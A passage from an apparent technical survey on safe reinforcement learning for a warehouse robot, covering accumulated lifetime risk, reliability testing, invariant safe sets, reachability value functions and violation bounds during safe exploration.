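The maximum covers every possible next state $s'$, and damage is 1 if the move could cause harm and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. If two packers might step out in an aisle, one after the other, a robot needs a budget of 2 to use that aisle, and one with a budget of 1 has to go around.

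A fixed lifetime total suits rare and serious harms but works badly for close passes, because a robot that might have one on every trip would need a limit as high as the number of trips it will ever make. For such frequent events, designers can instead limit the long-run average per decision. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes that a limit on discounted cost may not enforce the corresponding limit on this average.

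But a finite amount of harm has no effect on the long-run average. If the robot strikes one person in $N$ decisions, its average is $1/N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. The average can be zero even if the harm never stops, as long as it becomes rare enough. A robot that strikes someone at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would strike about 38,000 people in its ten years, but its long-run average would still be zero.

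Guarantees for learning algorithms often ensure that the average excess cost shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. For example, the algorithm in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* keeps both the lost reward and the total excess cost after $T$ decisions to roughly a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on that growth rate for both at once.

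Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, fix this by making failure permanent in the model. The agent earns 1 for each step in a permitted state and 0 otherwise, and once it leaves the permitted states it can never return. The long-run average reward is then 0 for any run with a failure, however late, and 1 for any run without one, so the expected average equals the probability of never failing.

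Omidi and colleagues use a linear program to find the policy that maximises this probability. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a moving object, and report that it converged faster and gave better solutions than a discounted method. In the discounted method, the size of the set that counts as safe depends on the discount factor. Their method needs a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, which the designers of a learning robot usually don't have.

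Learning is also harder in a continuing task because nothing resets the agent. A learner normally estimates how a policy change would affect reward and cost from the starting state, but a robot on the warehouse floor can only estimate this from its current state. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that these estimates still give a useful direction for changing the policy if the robot would go on to visit similar states from either one. This condition holds when the effect of the robot's starting point fades quickly relative to how far ahead the discount factor makes it look. If the effect takes 50 decisions to fade, $\gamma$ should be about 0.99.

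The proof assumes ergodicity, meaning that under any policy the agent's long-run behaviour is the same wherever it starts. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) says most work on average-reward problems with general policies makes this assumption. An injury violates the assumption, so these methods suit only constraints on events that the robot can recover from, such as close passes.

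### How small risks accumulate

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot strikes someone at its next decision, given that it has not struck anyone so far. It gets through one decision safely with probability $1-p$, two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $T$ with probability $(1-p)^T$. The probability of at least one strike is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^T \approx 1-e^{-pT}.$$

With $p$ equal to one in a billion, the risk for an eight-hour shift is about one in 3,500. Over the robot's lifetime of 1.44 billion decisions, the risk is 76 per cent. To keep the lifetime risk to one in a thousand, $p$ must be about $7 \times 10^{-13}$.

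The same formula applies to shifts. A chance constraint that allows a strike on one shift in a thousand permits a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one strike over 5,000 shifts.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered software that processes ten inputs a second. If its probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$, its probability of failure on each input can be at most about $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$.

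Risk per decision can mislead, because a robot that decides twice as often does not become twice as dangerous. Stating the target per hour is clearer. A lifetime risk of one in a thousand over 40,000 hours is $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. If a company has 1,000 robots that each meet this target, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them strikes somebody over their lifetimes.

### How much testing would be enough

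The designers might try to show that the robot meets this target by running it for many hours without a strike. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of no strikes in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ hours without a strike, they can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

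For a rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, the rule requires 120 million hours of testing. A thousand robots working 4,000 hours a year would take 30 years to complete the test, three times the robot's service life. If one of them struck somebody during the test, the required time would rise to about 190 million hours.

Butler and Finelli's target is stricter still. They calculate that one copy of their software would be expected to run for about 1.1 million years before failing, and that even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would be expected only after 114 years. Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem. In one program they examined, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and finding the last one would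 take about 340,000 years.

Systems that act rarely can be tested much more quickly, because a computer can run through years of their inputs in a short time. Simulation might also provide millions of robot hours cheaply, but those hours are only useful as evidence if simulated packers behave like real ones, including in situations the designers did not expect.

Evidence from before the test can also help. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious method for combining it with test results. Assessors state only how confident they are that the failure rate is below some engineering goal, and the method assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

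Suppose the robot's designers are 90 per cent confident before testing that its rate is at most a tenth of the target. Under this method, 33 million hours without a strike would make them 95 per cent confident that it meets the target. If they start with only 50 per cent confidence, they need 131 million hours, so the saving depends almost entirely on how good the earlier evidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. (They also stress that this kind of confidence, a probability that the claim is true, differs from the kind in the rule of three.)

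All these figures assume that the robot and its surroundings stay the same during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that frequent software updates may make the amount of testing for autonomous vehicles prohibitive. A robot that learns while it operates is an extreme case, since each change to its policy may change its failure rate, and the earlier test hours come from the old policy. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even longer.

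### Operation without end

If the risk at each decision never falls below some fixed positive level $p$, the probability of surviving $T$ decisions is at most $(1-p)^T$. This bound tends to zero as $T$ grows, so an agent that operates forever is certain to fail eventually.

Such a floor is realistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and that engineers should aim for "safe enough". Zhao and colleagues add that even perfect software would leave some risk from hardware, such as a tyre failing on a highway.

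This is less alarming for a robot with a retirement date. At $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, the average time to the first strike is 40 million hours, or 10,000 years of work, and the company will scrap the robot after ten years. Maintenance also keeps the risk from growing. Suppose brake wear doubles the hourly risk every year. Over ten years, the total is then about 1,023 times the first year's risk, but only ten times if a yearly service restores the brakes. Maintenance cannot remove the minimum hourly risk, though, and a company that replaces each retired robot with a new one keeps accumulating risk.

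An agent can have a positive chance of never failing only if its risk keeps shrinking or reaches zero. If $p_t$ is the risk at decision $t$, the probability of ever failing is at most the sum of all the $p_t$. When each $p_t$ is below 1, the chance of never failing is positive exactly when this sum is finite. One schedule that works is

$$p_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}, \qquad \text{because} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6},$$

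so the total risk is at most $\delta$. It isn't enough for the risk merely to approach zero. With $p_t = \delta/t$ the sum is infinite and failure is certain, although with $\delta = 0.001$ the risk over the robot's 1.44 billion decisions is only about 2 per cent.

The schedule is a bad choice for the robot's individual decisions. With $\delta = 0.001$, it becomes stricter than an equal division of the lifetime risk after 49 minutes, and it allows a risk of $3 \times 10^{-22}$ for the last decision. It is more useful when nobody knows in advance how many events there will be, as with updates to the policy. The first update could carry a 0.06 per cent risk of introducing a dangerous fault, and the fortieth a risk of about one in 2.6 million.

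Physical risk is harder to reduce because random disturbances continue for as long as the robot operates. Engineers often model these disturbances as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) explains that with such noise there is always some probability of leaving the safe set in the next moment, and that this risk can accumulate until long-term safety is unlikely.

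In a later paper, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, propose a controller that takes this accumulation into account. It uses the probability $F$ of staying safe over a long window ahead, which they can calculate in advance. At each moment, it permits only actions for which

$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\big(F-(1-\epsilon)\big),$$

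where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable risk and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. While $F$ is above $1-\epsilon$, it may fall slowly. Once it reaches that level, the controller may only take actions that keep it steady or raise it on average.

They compared the new controller in simulation with three controllers that restrict only the next moment, and made each one take the riskiest action it allowed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the new controller kept the probability of safety close to 0.9, but the other three did not keep it high. Another test included a region that was still safe but from which the controller could no longer prevent failure. The new controller kept the probability of safety near 0.8 in this test, while it fell to zero with the others.

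The window in these tests was 10 units of time, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a chance constraint on a single shift. If an agent has an independent 90 per cent chance of staying safe in each window, its chance of staying safe for 50 windows in a row is about 0.5 per cent.

In their first test system, risk shrinks over time even without any control. The state drifts away from the danger while noise pushes it back and forth, and the further it drifts, the smaller the remaining risk becomes. A standard formula therefore gives it an 86 per cent chance of never failing. A warehouse robot cannot keep drifting away from danger, because it works in a limited space and has to keep coming back to the people in it.

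In a limited space, an agent has a chance of staying safe forever only if there is somewhere it can stay with no risk at all. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) calls this place an "attractor" inside the safe set. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that, for systems with bounded disturbances, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbances. Without such a set, from every state, some sequence of disturbances can take the system out of the safe set. The probability of this happening within a certain number of steps is always above some fixed positive level, so the system eventually leaves the safe set.

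Risk stops accumulating once the system is inside a robust invariant set, so Wu and colleagues only have to bound the risk on the way there. If each of the $K$ steps there goes as planned with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the system stays safe forever with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$. For example, if a robot needs 600 decisions to reach a locked charging bay, and each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, its total risk is less than one in a million, however long it stays there.

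The risk inside the set has to be exactly zero. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that a bound on a model's error over one step does not, in general, give a bound over unlimited time. If the designers' model puts the risk in the bay at zero but the true risk is one in a trillion per decision, the model's prediction for the next hour is almost exactly right. Over unlimited time, though, an agent that stays in the bay is certain to fail, while the model still puts the probability of failure at zero.

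## Staying where safety can be kept indefinitely

A warehouse robot locked in its charging bay can stay safe indefinitely, but it can't make deliveries. To work among people for ten years, it needs a much larger set of safe states that it can always remain within, including many in which it is moving.

The robot can be outside such a set even if it has struck nobody so far. Suppose it is travelling down a narrow aisle at 2 metres per second and a packer is standing 1.5 metres ahead. The robot needs 2 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the packer one second later, at 1 metre per second. A cost function that counts only contact stays at zero for that second, although the mistake has already happened.

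*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the same example with a car and a wall. Distance is an even less reliable guide to safety when obstacles move, because a robot can be far from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it.

### Unrecoverable states and invariant sets

For the warehouse robot, the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ includes every state in which it is touching a person. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of actions can prevent an eventual violation. The state with the packer 1.5 metres ahead is unrecoverable, though it is not in the failure set.

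A set of states is controlled invariant if, in every state of the set, the agent has at least one action that is certain to keep it in the set. An invariant safe set is a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states, so an agent that starts in one can avoid failure forever.

In a warehouse where nobody else moves, the states in which the robot is standing still and touching nobody form an invariant safe set, since the robot can always keep standing still. But a robot confined to this set could never make a delivery, so designers want the largest set they can find. The union of any controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because in each state the robot can still take the action that kept it in the original set. The union of all invariant safe sets is therefore the largest one, written $\Omega^*$.

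For a robot heading straight towards a stationary person, Derajić gives a formula. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, with maximum braking $b$, the robot is in $\Omega^*$ exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The warehouse robot needs half a metre to stop at 1 metre per second and 2 metres at twice that speed. A rule that it must always stay one metre away would be stricter than necessary at the lower speed and inadequate at the higher one.

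### From a lifetime requirement to a rule for each action

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a safety-critical MDP as an ordinary MDP with a failure set. The agent maximises expected discounted reward, subject to

$$\Pr\big[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\big] = 1.$$

This constraint covers every decision the agent will ever make, which looks impossible to check. But for an agent that starts in $\Omega^*$, it is equivalent to a rule about one decision at a time. In each state $s$, the agent may take only actions from the set

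$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state is in } \Omega^*\}.$$

The rule is sufficient because an agent that follows it remains in $\Omega^*$ after every decision. It is also necessary. If a policy sometimes takes an action that could lead outside $\Omega^*$, the agent may reach a state from which no policy can rule out failure, so its probability of staying safe forever is below 1.

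Inside $\Omega^*$, the agent never runs out of permitted actions. These actions depend only on the present state, so the agent doesn't have to remember what has happened, whereas under an anytime constraint it would.

They also depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely those outcomes are. If a packer steps out in front of the robot on even one trip in a million, the robot may not drive past the shelf at full speed. Oh and colleagues therefore use the average over uncertain outcomes for the reward and the worst case for safety.

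A CMDP with a budget of zero imposes the same requirement, but a standard learner has to incur costs to discover what is forbidden. An agent that already has $\Omega^*$ can exclude unsafe actions from its first decision onward.

### Computing the largest set

When there are finitely many states, designers can find $\Omega^*$ by elimination:

1. Start with every state outside the failure set.
2. Remove each state in which every action has some possible outcome outside the current set.
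3. Repeat the second step until a round removes nothing.

As a small example, suppose the robot can move at 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. Once a second, it can slow down by 1 metre per second, keep its speed or speed up by 1. It then travels for the next second at the average of its old and new speeds. A stationary person is straight ahead. If the robot stops at distance zero, it has just avoided contact, and a distance below zero means it has hit the person.

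The table shows the round in which the procedure removes each state.

| Speed | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 m/s | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 m/s | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | safe | safe |

A robot that brakes from 2 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in the next second, so the first round removes the three states at that speed with less than 1.5 metres of room. It also removes the state at distance zero and 1 metre per second, because braking from there takes half a metre.

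The state with a speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 1.5 metres remains after the first round, because the robot can avoid hitting anyone for one more second by braking. But braking takes it to distance zero at 1 metre per second, a state that the first round removed, so the second round removes this state too. The third round changes nothing. The 13 remaining states are exactly those that the formula allows.

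The result also gives the permitted actions. When the robot is 2.5 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second, it may brake or keep its speed, but it may not speed up, because that would leave it 1 metre away at full speed. When it is 2 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, it may only brake.

The procedure always finishes, since each round except the last removes at least one state. It also never removes a state that belongs to an invariant safe set. Every state in such a set has an action that keeps the agent in the set, so no state in the set can be the first one removed from it.

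### The safety value function

Elimination only sorts states into safe and unsafe. A safety value function also gives the margin. Let $g(s)$ be the present margin, such as the distance to the nearest person, which is negative in the failure set. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t).$$

$\Omega^*$ consists of the states where $V$ is at least zero. For the braking robot, Derajić derives

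$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the distance left over after braking. At 1.5 metres and full speed it is −0.5, because the robot is half a metre short of the room it needs.

When each action has a single outcome $f(s,a)$, the value obeys a recursion, which *CrossSafe* (2026) uses to build safety checks for robots:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The margin over the whole future is the smaller of the margin now and the best margin available from the next state onwards. To compute it, designers set $V$ equal to $g$ everywhere and apply this recursion repeatedly. In the grid example, the state at 1.5 metres and full speed starts with a value of 1.5, which falls to 0 after one round and to −0.5 after two.

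Engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It can also include disturbances, such as gusts of wind or moving people. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual form, a game in which the agent tries to keep the margin high against disturbances chosen to lower it. A state is then safe only if the agent can avoid failure under every disturbance the game allows.

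Learning $V$ from experience is harder than learning an ordinary value function, because the recursion has more than one solution. Suppose the robot is parked 3 metres from the nearest person and stays there. Its next state is the same as its current one, so the recursion becomes $V = \min\{3, V\}$. The right answer is 3, but −10 also satisfies the equation. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains the general problem: the recursion is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different starting guesses closer together.

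The usual remedy, due to Fisac and colleagues, is a discounted recursion:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now 3. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original value function.

But for any smaller $\gamma$, discounting can make a state look safer than it is, because the discounted value includes some of the present margin. Suppose the robot is moving at full speed, 1.95 metres from a person, and chooses an action ten times a second. The state's true value is −0.05, so the robot cannot avoid a collision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is about +0.09, and a designer who relied on the sign would call the state safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that any method combining reachability analysis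 with reinforcement learning must keep the original meaning of the safe set.

### Beyond six dimensions

The standard way to compute $V$ for a physical system is to divide the state space into a grid. With 100 points for each quantity, the grid has 10,000 points for a robot described by distance and speed, and a trillion for one described by six quantities. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at six continuous dimensions. The warehouse robot's position, heading and speed take up four dimensions, and the position and velocity of one packer add four more.

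Computing a solution can also be too slow. Derajić reports that one solution can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables, and the robot needs a new one whenever it detects a new arrangement of the people around it.

Considering people one at a time can reduce the work. Derajić computes a value function for the robot and a single moving obstacle, using their relative position, so the same result applies wherever they meet. A program then combines the results for everyone nearby. This is only approximate, because a robot that could swerve left to avoid one person and right to avoid another may be unable to avoid both.

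Another method does not need a grid. For many robots, the safest manoeuvre always uses the controls at their limits, such as full braking or full steering. Derajić searches over sequences of these extreme actions and trains a neural network on the results, which gives approximate value functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

A neural network's mistakes are particularly dangerous near the edge of the safe set, because a policy that maximises reward often operates there. Derajić limits these mistakes by making the network predict only how much to subtract from the measured distance. This correction can't be negative, so the network can never classify a state inside a detected obstacle as safe. But it can still underestimate the correction. If it predicts a braking distance of 1.4 metres instead of 2, it will classify a state 1.5 metres from the obstacle as safe.

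Oh and colleagues used a learned value function to check the actions of a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities while it learned two driving tasks. The car still broke the safety rules sometimes, though less often than with two standard learning methods. They then replaced the value function with a simulation of what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop. With the simulation, the car broke no safety rules in any run.

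In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build an invariant set on the same principle. They start with a small set they have proved invariant and a backup policy that steers the system toward it. A state belongs to the larger set if, in simulation, the backup policy brings the system from that state to the small set within a fixed time without entering a forbidden state.

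For the warehouse robot, the small set could be the states in which it is standing still, and the backup policy could be to brake. The designers don't have to prove that the backup policy is good, because a poor one only shrinks the larger safe set by making fewer simulations succeed. Yun and colleagues trained the backup policy with reinforcement learning to make that larger set as big as possible, and their method kept a simulated drone with ten state variables safe in every test. The proof requires that the designers know exactly how the system moves and that its motion has no randomness.

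### When some harm is unavoidable

Randomness can make $\Omega^*$ too small to be useful, for example when a packer could step out from behind a shelf at any time. Designers can then allow a limited amount of harm or work with the probability of harm.

The first approach can use Castellano and colleagues' $k^*(s,a)$, the smallest budget that makes an action safe. If damage means entering the failure set, the states where at least one action has a $k^*$ of zero are exactly those that remain after the elimination procedure. A larger budget can add states.

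To calculate $k^*$, designers only need to know which transitions are possible. Castellano and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner will have seen every possible transition after

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each action in each state, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\mu$ is the probability of the rarest possible transition. They call this sample-efficient, and it is when nothing important is rare. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and a $\mu$ of one in a thousand, the learner needs about 20,000 samples for each pair. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a billion, it needs about 20 billion. Over 1.44 billion decisions, a robot could well meet a danger of that kind that its designers never saw in the data.

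Castellano and colleagues also compared their constraint with one that limits only average damage, using a simple task. At each decision, the agent could go left, for one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and end the run. If damage must never exceed 5 units in any run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If damage must only average at most 5 units per run, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each decision. That policy causes more than 5 units of damage on about a third of runs and at least 20 on about one run in 38.

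Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the second approach and replace membership of the safe set with a probability. Let $\phi^\pi(s)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ ever enters the failure set. It satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\Big\{\mathbf{1}(s \in \mathcal{F}),\; \mathbb{E}\big(\phi^\pi(s')\big)\Big\},$$

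where $s'$ is the next state. If the robot passes a shelf with a 2 per cent chance of an unavoidable strike, and otherwise reaches an aisle where the remaining risk is 0.1 per cent, the total is about 2.1 per cent.

Ganai and colleagues started from an earlier method called reachability-constrained reinforcement learning. Its agent maximises reward while staying in the safe set or, if it is already outside, minimises its worst future violation. They object that such an agent may never return to the safe set even when it can. Once it can no longer avoid passing 20 centimetres from someone, it also has no reason to avoid a hundred passes at 30 centimetres, because these don't change the worst case. The method also assumes that neither the environment nor the policy is random.

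Their own method minimises total discounted cost outside the safe set, so every further violation counts. In between, it weights the two aims by the estimated probability that even the safest policy will fail. They prove that the agent returns to the safe set whenever it can, provided nothing is random and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The experiments used simulated robots with up to 76 observed quantities. In a task where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, the earlier method earned slightly more reward than the new method but had over three times as many violations. On a running robot, the new method had no violations and earned the highest reward of the safety methods. A standard Lagrangian learner with its budget set to zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

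Ganai and colleagues discount the estimated probability of failure to make learning converge. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain failure 69 decisions away counts as a 50 per cent risk. They leave open how to limit violations during training and how to guarantee safety for an agent that has only one lifetime to learn.

### Safe sets for an expected-cost budget

Brahmanage and Kumar apply the idea of a safe set to the ordinary CMDP, where the limit is on expected discounted cost. They first ignore the reward and calculate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with budget $\delta$ may then take only actions for which $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. The safe set depends on the budget, so a state that is safe with a budget of 5 may be unsafe with a budget of 1.

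Updating the budget by subtracting each cost as it occurs fails when outcomes are random. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, the robot has a budget of 0.5 and is about to enter an aisle. Half the time the aisle is empty and costs nothing. Otherwise it is crowded, and the robot cannot avoid one close pass, which costs 1. The expected cost is 0.5, so the robot may enter. If it meets a crowd, it still has a budget of only 0.5 but needs 1, so no action is permitted.

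Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. The robot now gets a budget of 1 in the crowded aisle and 0 in the empty one, which averages 0.5. It always has a permitted action, and its expected cost stays within the original budget. But its budget grows whenever it is unlucky, so a robot that meets one crowd after another gets a new allowance each time, and nothing limits its total cost on a single run.

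The method learns only from existing records. Its average cost stayed within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, which none of the four main competing methods achieved. But the results behind these averages varied a lot. In one button-pressing task, the average was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs cannot be negative, some results must have been far above the limit.

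Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy to steer a simulated ship, using about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait. The safety measure counted approaches within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested fifth of the scenarios, human captains came that close 30 per cent of the time and the learned policy 26 per cent. The policy got the ship to its destination in 88 per cent of runs. A competing method reduced close approaches to 11 per cent but never got the ship to its destination.

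In a grid-world test, no policy could keep even the expected cost within the limit when the agent's moves went in the wrong direction too often.

### What the safe set depends on

Noise can make it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty. If Gaussian noise can push the robot into a person from every state, the elimination procedure removes all states in the first round, and $\Omega^*$ is empty.

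Designers avoid this by assuming limits on what can happen. For example, they might assume that packers walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. They also have to define failure as contact while the robot is moving, since a determined packer could always corner a robot and touch it. While the robot brakes from speed $v$, a packer walking towards it covers up to $1.5v$ metres, so the robot needs

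$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2} + 1.5\,v.$$

At full speed, the robot needs 5 metres of clearance instead of 2. With a packer one metre away, its speed limit is about 0.56 metres per second. In a dense crowd it may be unable to move at all, which Derajić says roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Looser limits therefore make the robot slower, while tighter ones are more likely to be exceeded. If someone runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 10 metres to stop in time and the guarantee no longer applies. The lifetime risk is then at most the probability that something ever exceeds the limits, which accumulates over the years.

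The set also depends on the robot's dynamics. When dust halves the robot's braking force, all full-speed states between 2 and 4 metres from a stationary person become unrecoverable, but the stored set still includes these states.

The robot can only use a safe set based on what it has seen. As it comes round the end of a shelf, it may discover a packer standing so close that the robot is already in an unrecoverable state. Derajić notes that when the set changes with each observation, the robot must also be safe under the next version, so it isn't enough for each version to be invariant. One solution is to assume that a person is standing just out of sight. If the robot can see only one metre past the shelf, it must then pass at no more than 1.4 metres per second, even when the aisle is empty.

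## Keeping the constraint while the agent is still learning

Designers can compute an invariant safe set only if they know how the robot brakes and what people might do. Otherwise, the robot has to learn some of this by acting. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without breaking the safety constraint.

Methods for safe exploration provide one of three guarantees. The weakest is that the final policy will be safe, which is enough for a robot that learns in a simulator. A stronger one limits the total violation during learning, so the robot may exceed its budget on some shifts as long as the total excess stays under a set limit. The strongest is that no violation ever occurs. A robot that keeps learning on the warehouse floor for ten years never reaches a final policy, so the weakest guarantee is of little use for it.

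### Why safe episodes must not cancel unsafe ones

Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, and each policy's expected cost should stay within a budget $d$. There are two ways to add up the violations over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Both totals are forms of violation regret. In the weak form, an episode below the budget counts as negative and cancels an equal excess in another episode, while in the strong form it counts as zero. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the strong form "hard" violation, and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls it "positive" violation.

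The difference between weak and strong violation is large for the robot that chose between two routes with a Lagrangian method. Route A had an expected cost of 1, route B had none, and the budget was 0.5 per trip. The robot took route A nine times in a row and then alternated. After 480 trips, a full shift, it had taken route A 244 times and route B 236 times. Its weak violation was 4 and its strong violation was 122. The weak total stays at about 4 however long the robot works, while the strong total grows by 0.5 every second trip.

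Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have zero weak violation and still be unsafe in every second episode, because this measure lets overly cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. If a vehicle crashes into a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't make up for it. They attribute the problem to Lagrangian methods oscillating around the best policy. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm.

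Even the strong form counts only expected cost. If the robot tosses a coin before every trip, each of its policies has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, so its strong violation is zero. But the robot still takes route A about 240 times in a shift, almost as often as the robot that alternates.

### Limiting the total

Müller and colleagues gave the first Lagrangian-type algorithm whose strong violation provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They add a term to the Lagrangian problem that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, and another that involves the square of the multiplier. These terms damp the swings, so the latest policy itself approaches the best one.

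The guarantee is weak over a long operational lifetime. According to Zuo and colleagues, the bound on total violation grows as $K^{0.93}$. If actual violation grew that fast, a robot that worked 100 times as many shifts would accumulate 72 times as much violation. Other algorithms have a bound that grows as $\sqrt{K}$, so it would be only 10 times as large for the same increase in shifts, but they guarantee only that the average of their policies approaches the best policy.

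Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps the strong violation nearly constant, with at most logarithmic growth. The agent aims for a stricter budget than the real one, by a margin that is large at first, when the agent knows little, and shrinks as data arrive. Earlier methods chose margins whose sum offset the sum of the errors, which works only if safe episodes are allowed to cancel unsafe ones. FlexDOME shrinks the margin no faster than the errors shrink, so the margin eventually covers the error in each episode. The tradeoff is that the bound on lost reward grows as $K^{5/6}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

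The agent does not need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist that stays below the budget by some margin. If the agent does not start with a safe policy, its first episodes may be unsafe. A small, fixed amount of total violation could be acceptable for close passes, but not for injuries.

### How an agent can stay safe from the start

Most methods that promise no violation at all follow the same steps:

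1. Start with a policy that is known to be safe.
2. Keep every model of the world that is consistent with the data so far.
3. Use only policies that are safe in all of those models.
4. Collect data, discard the models they contradict, and repeat with the larger set of safe policies.

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a new floor, and its designers know only that it will brake at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared. A person is standing two metres ahead. In the worst plausible model, the robot can stop in time only from 1.41 metres per second or less, so that is its speed limit. It then learns more about its braking without approaching anyone, by braking hard a few times in an empty aisle. This narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 and raises its speed limit at two metres to 1.90 metres per second, close to the true limit of 2.

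The robot might not have run those braking tests if it had only been seeking reward. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and that an agent which only seeks reward may never gather the data needed to show that this policy is safe. Safe exploration therefore needs some incentive to try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, as long as every plausible outcome is safe.

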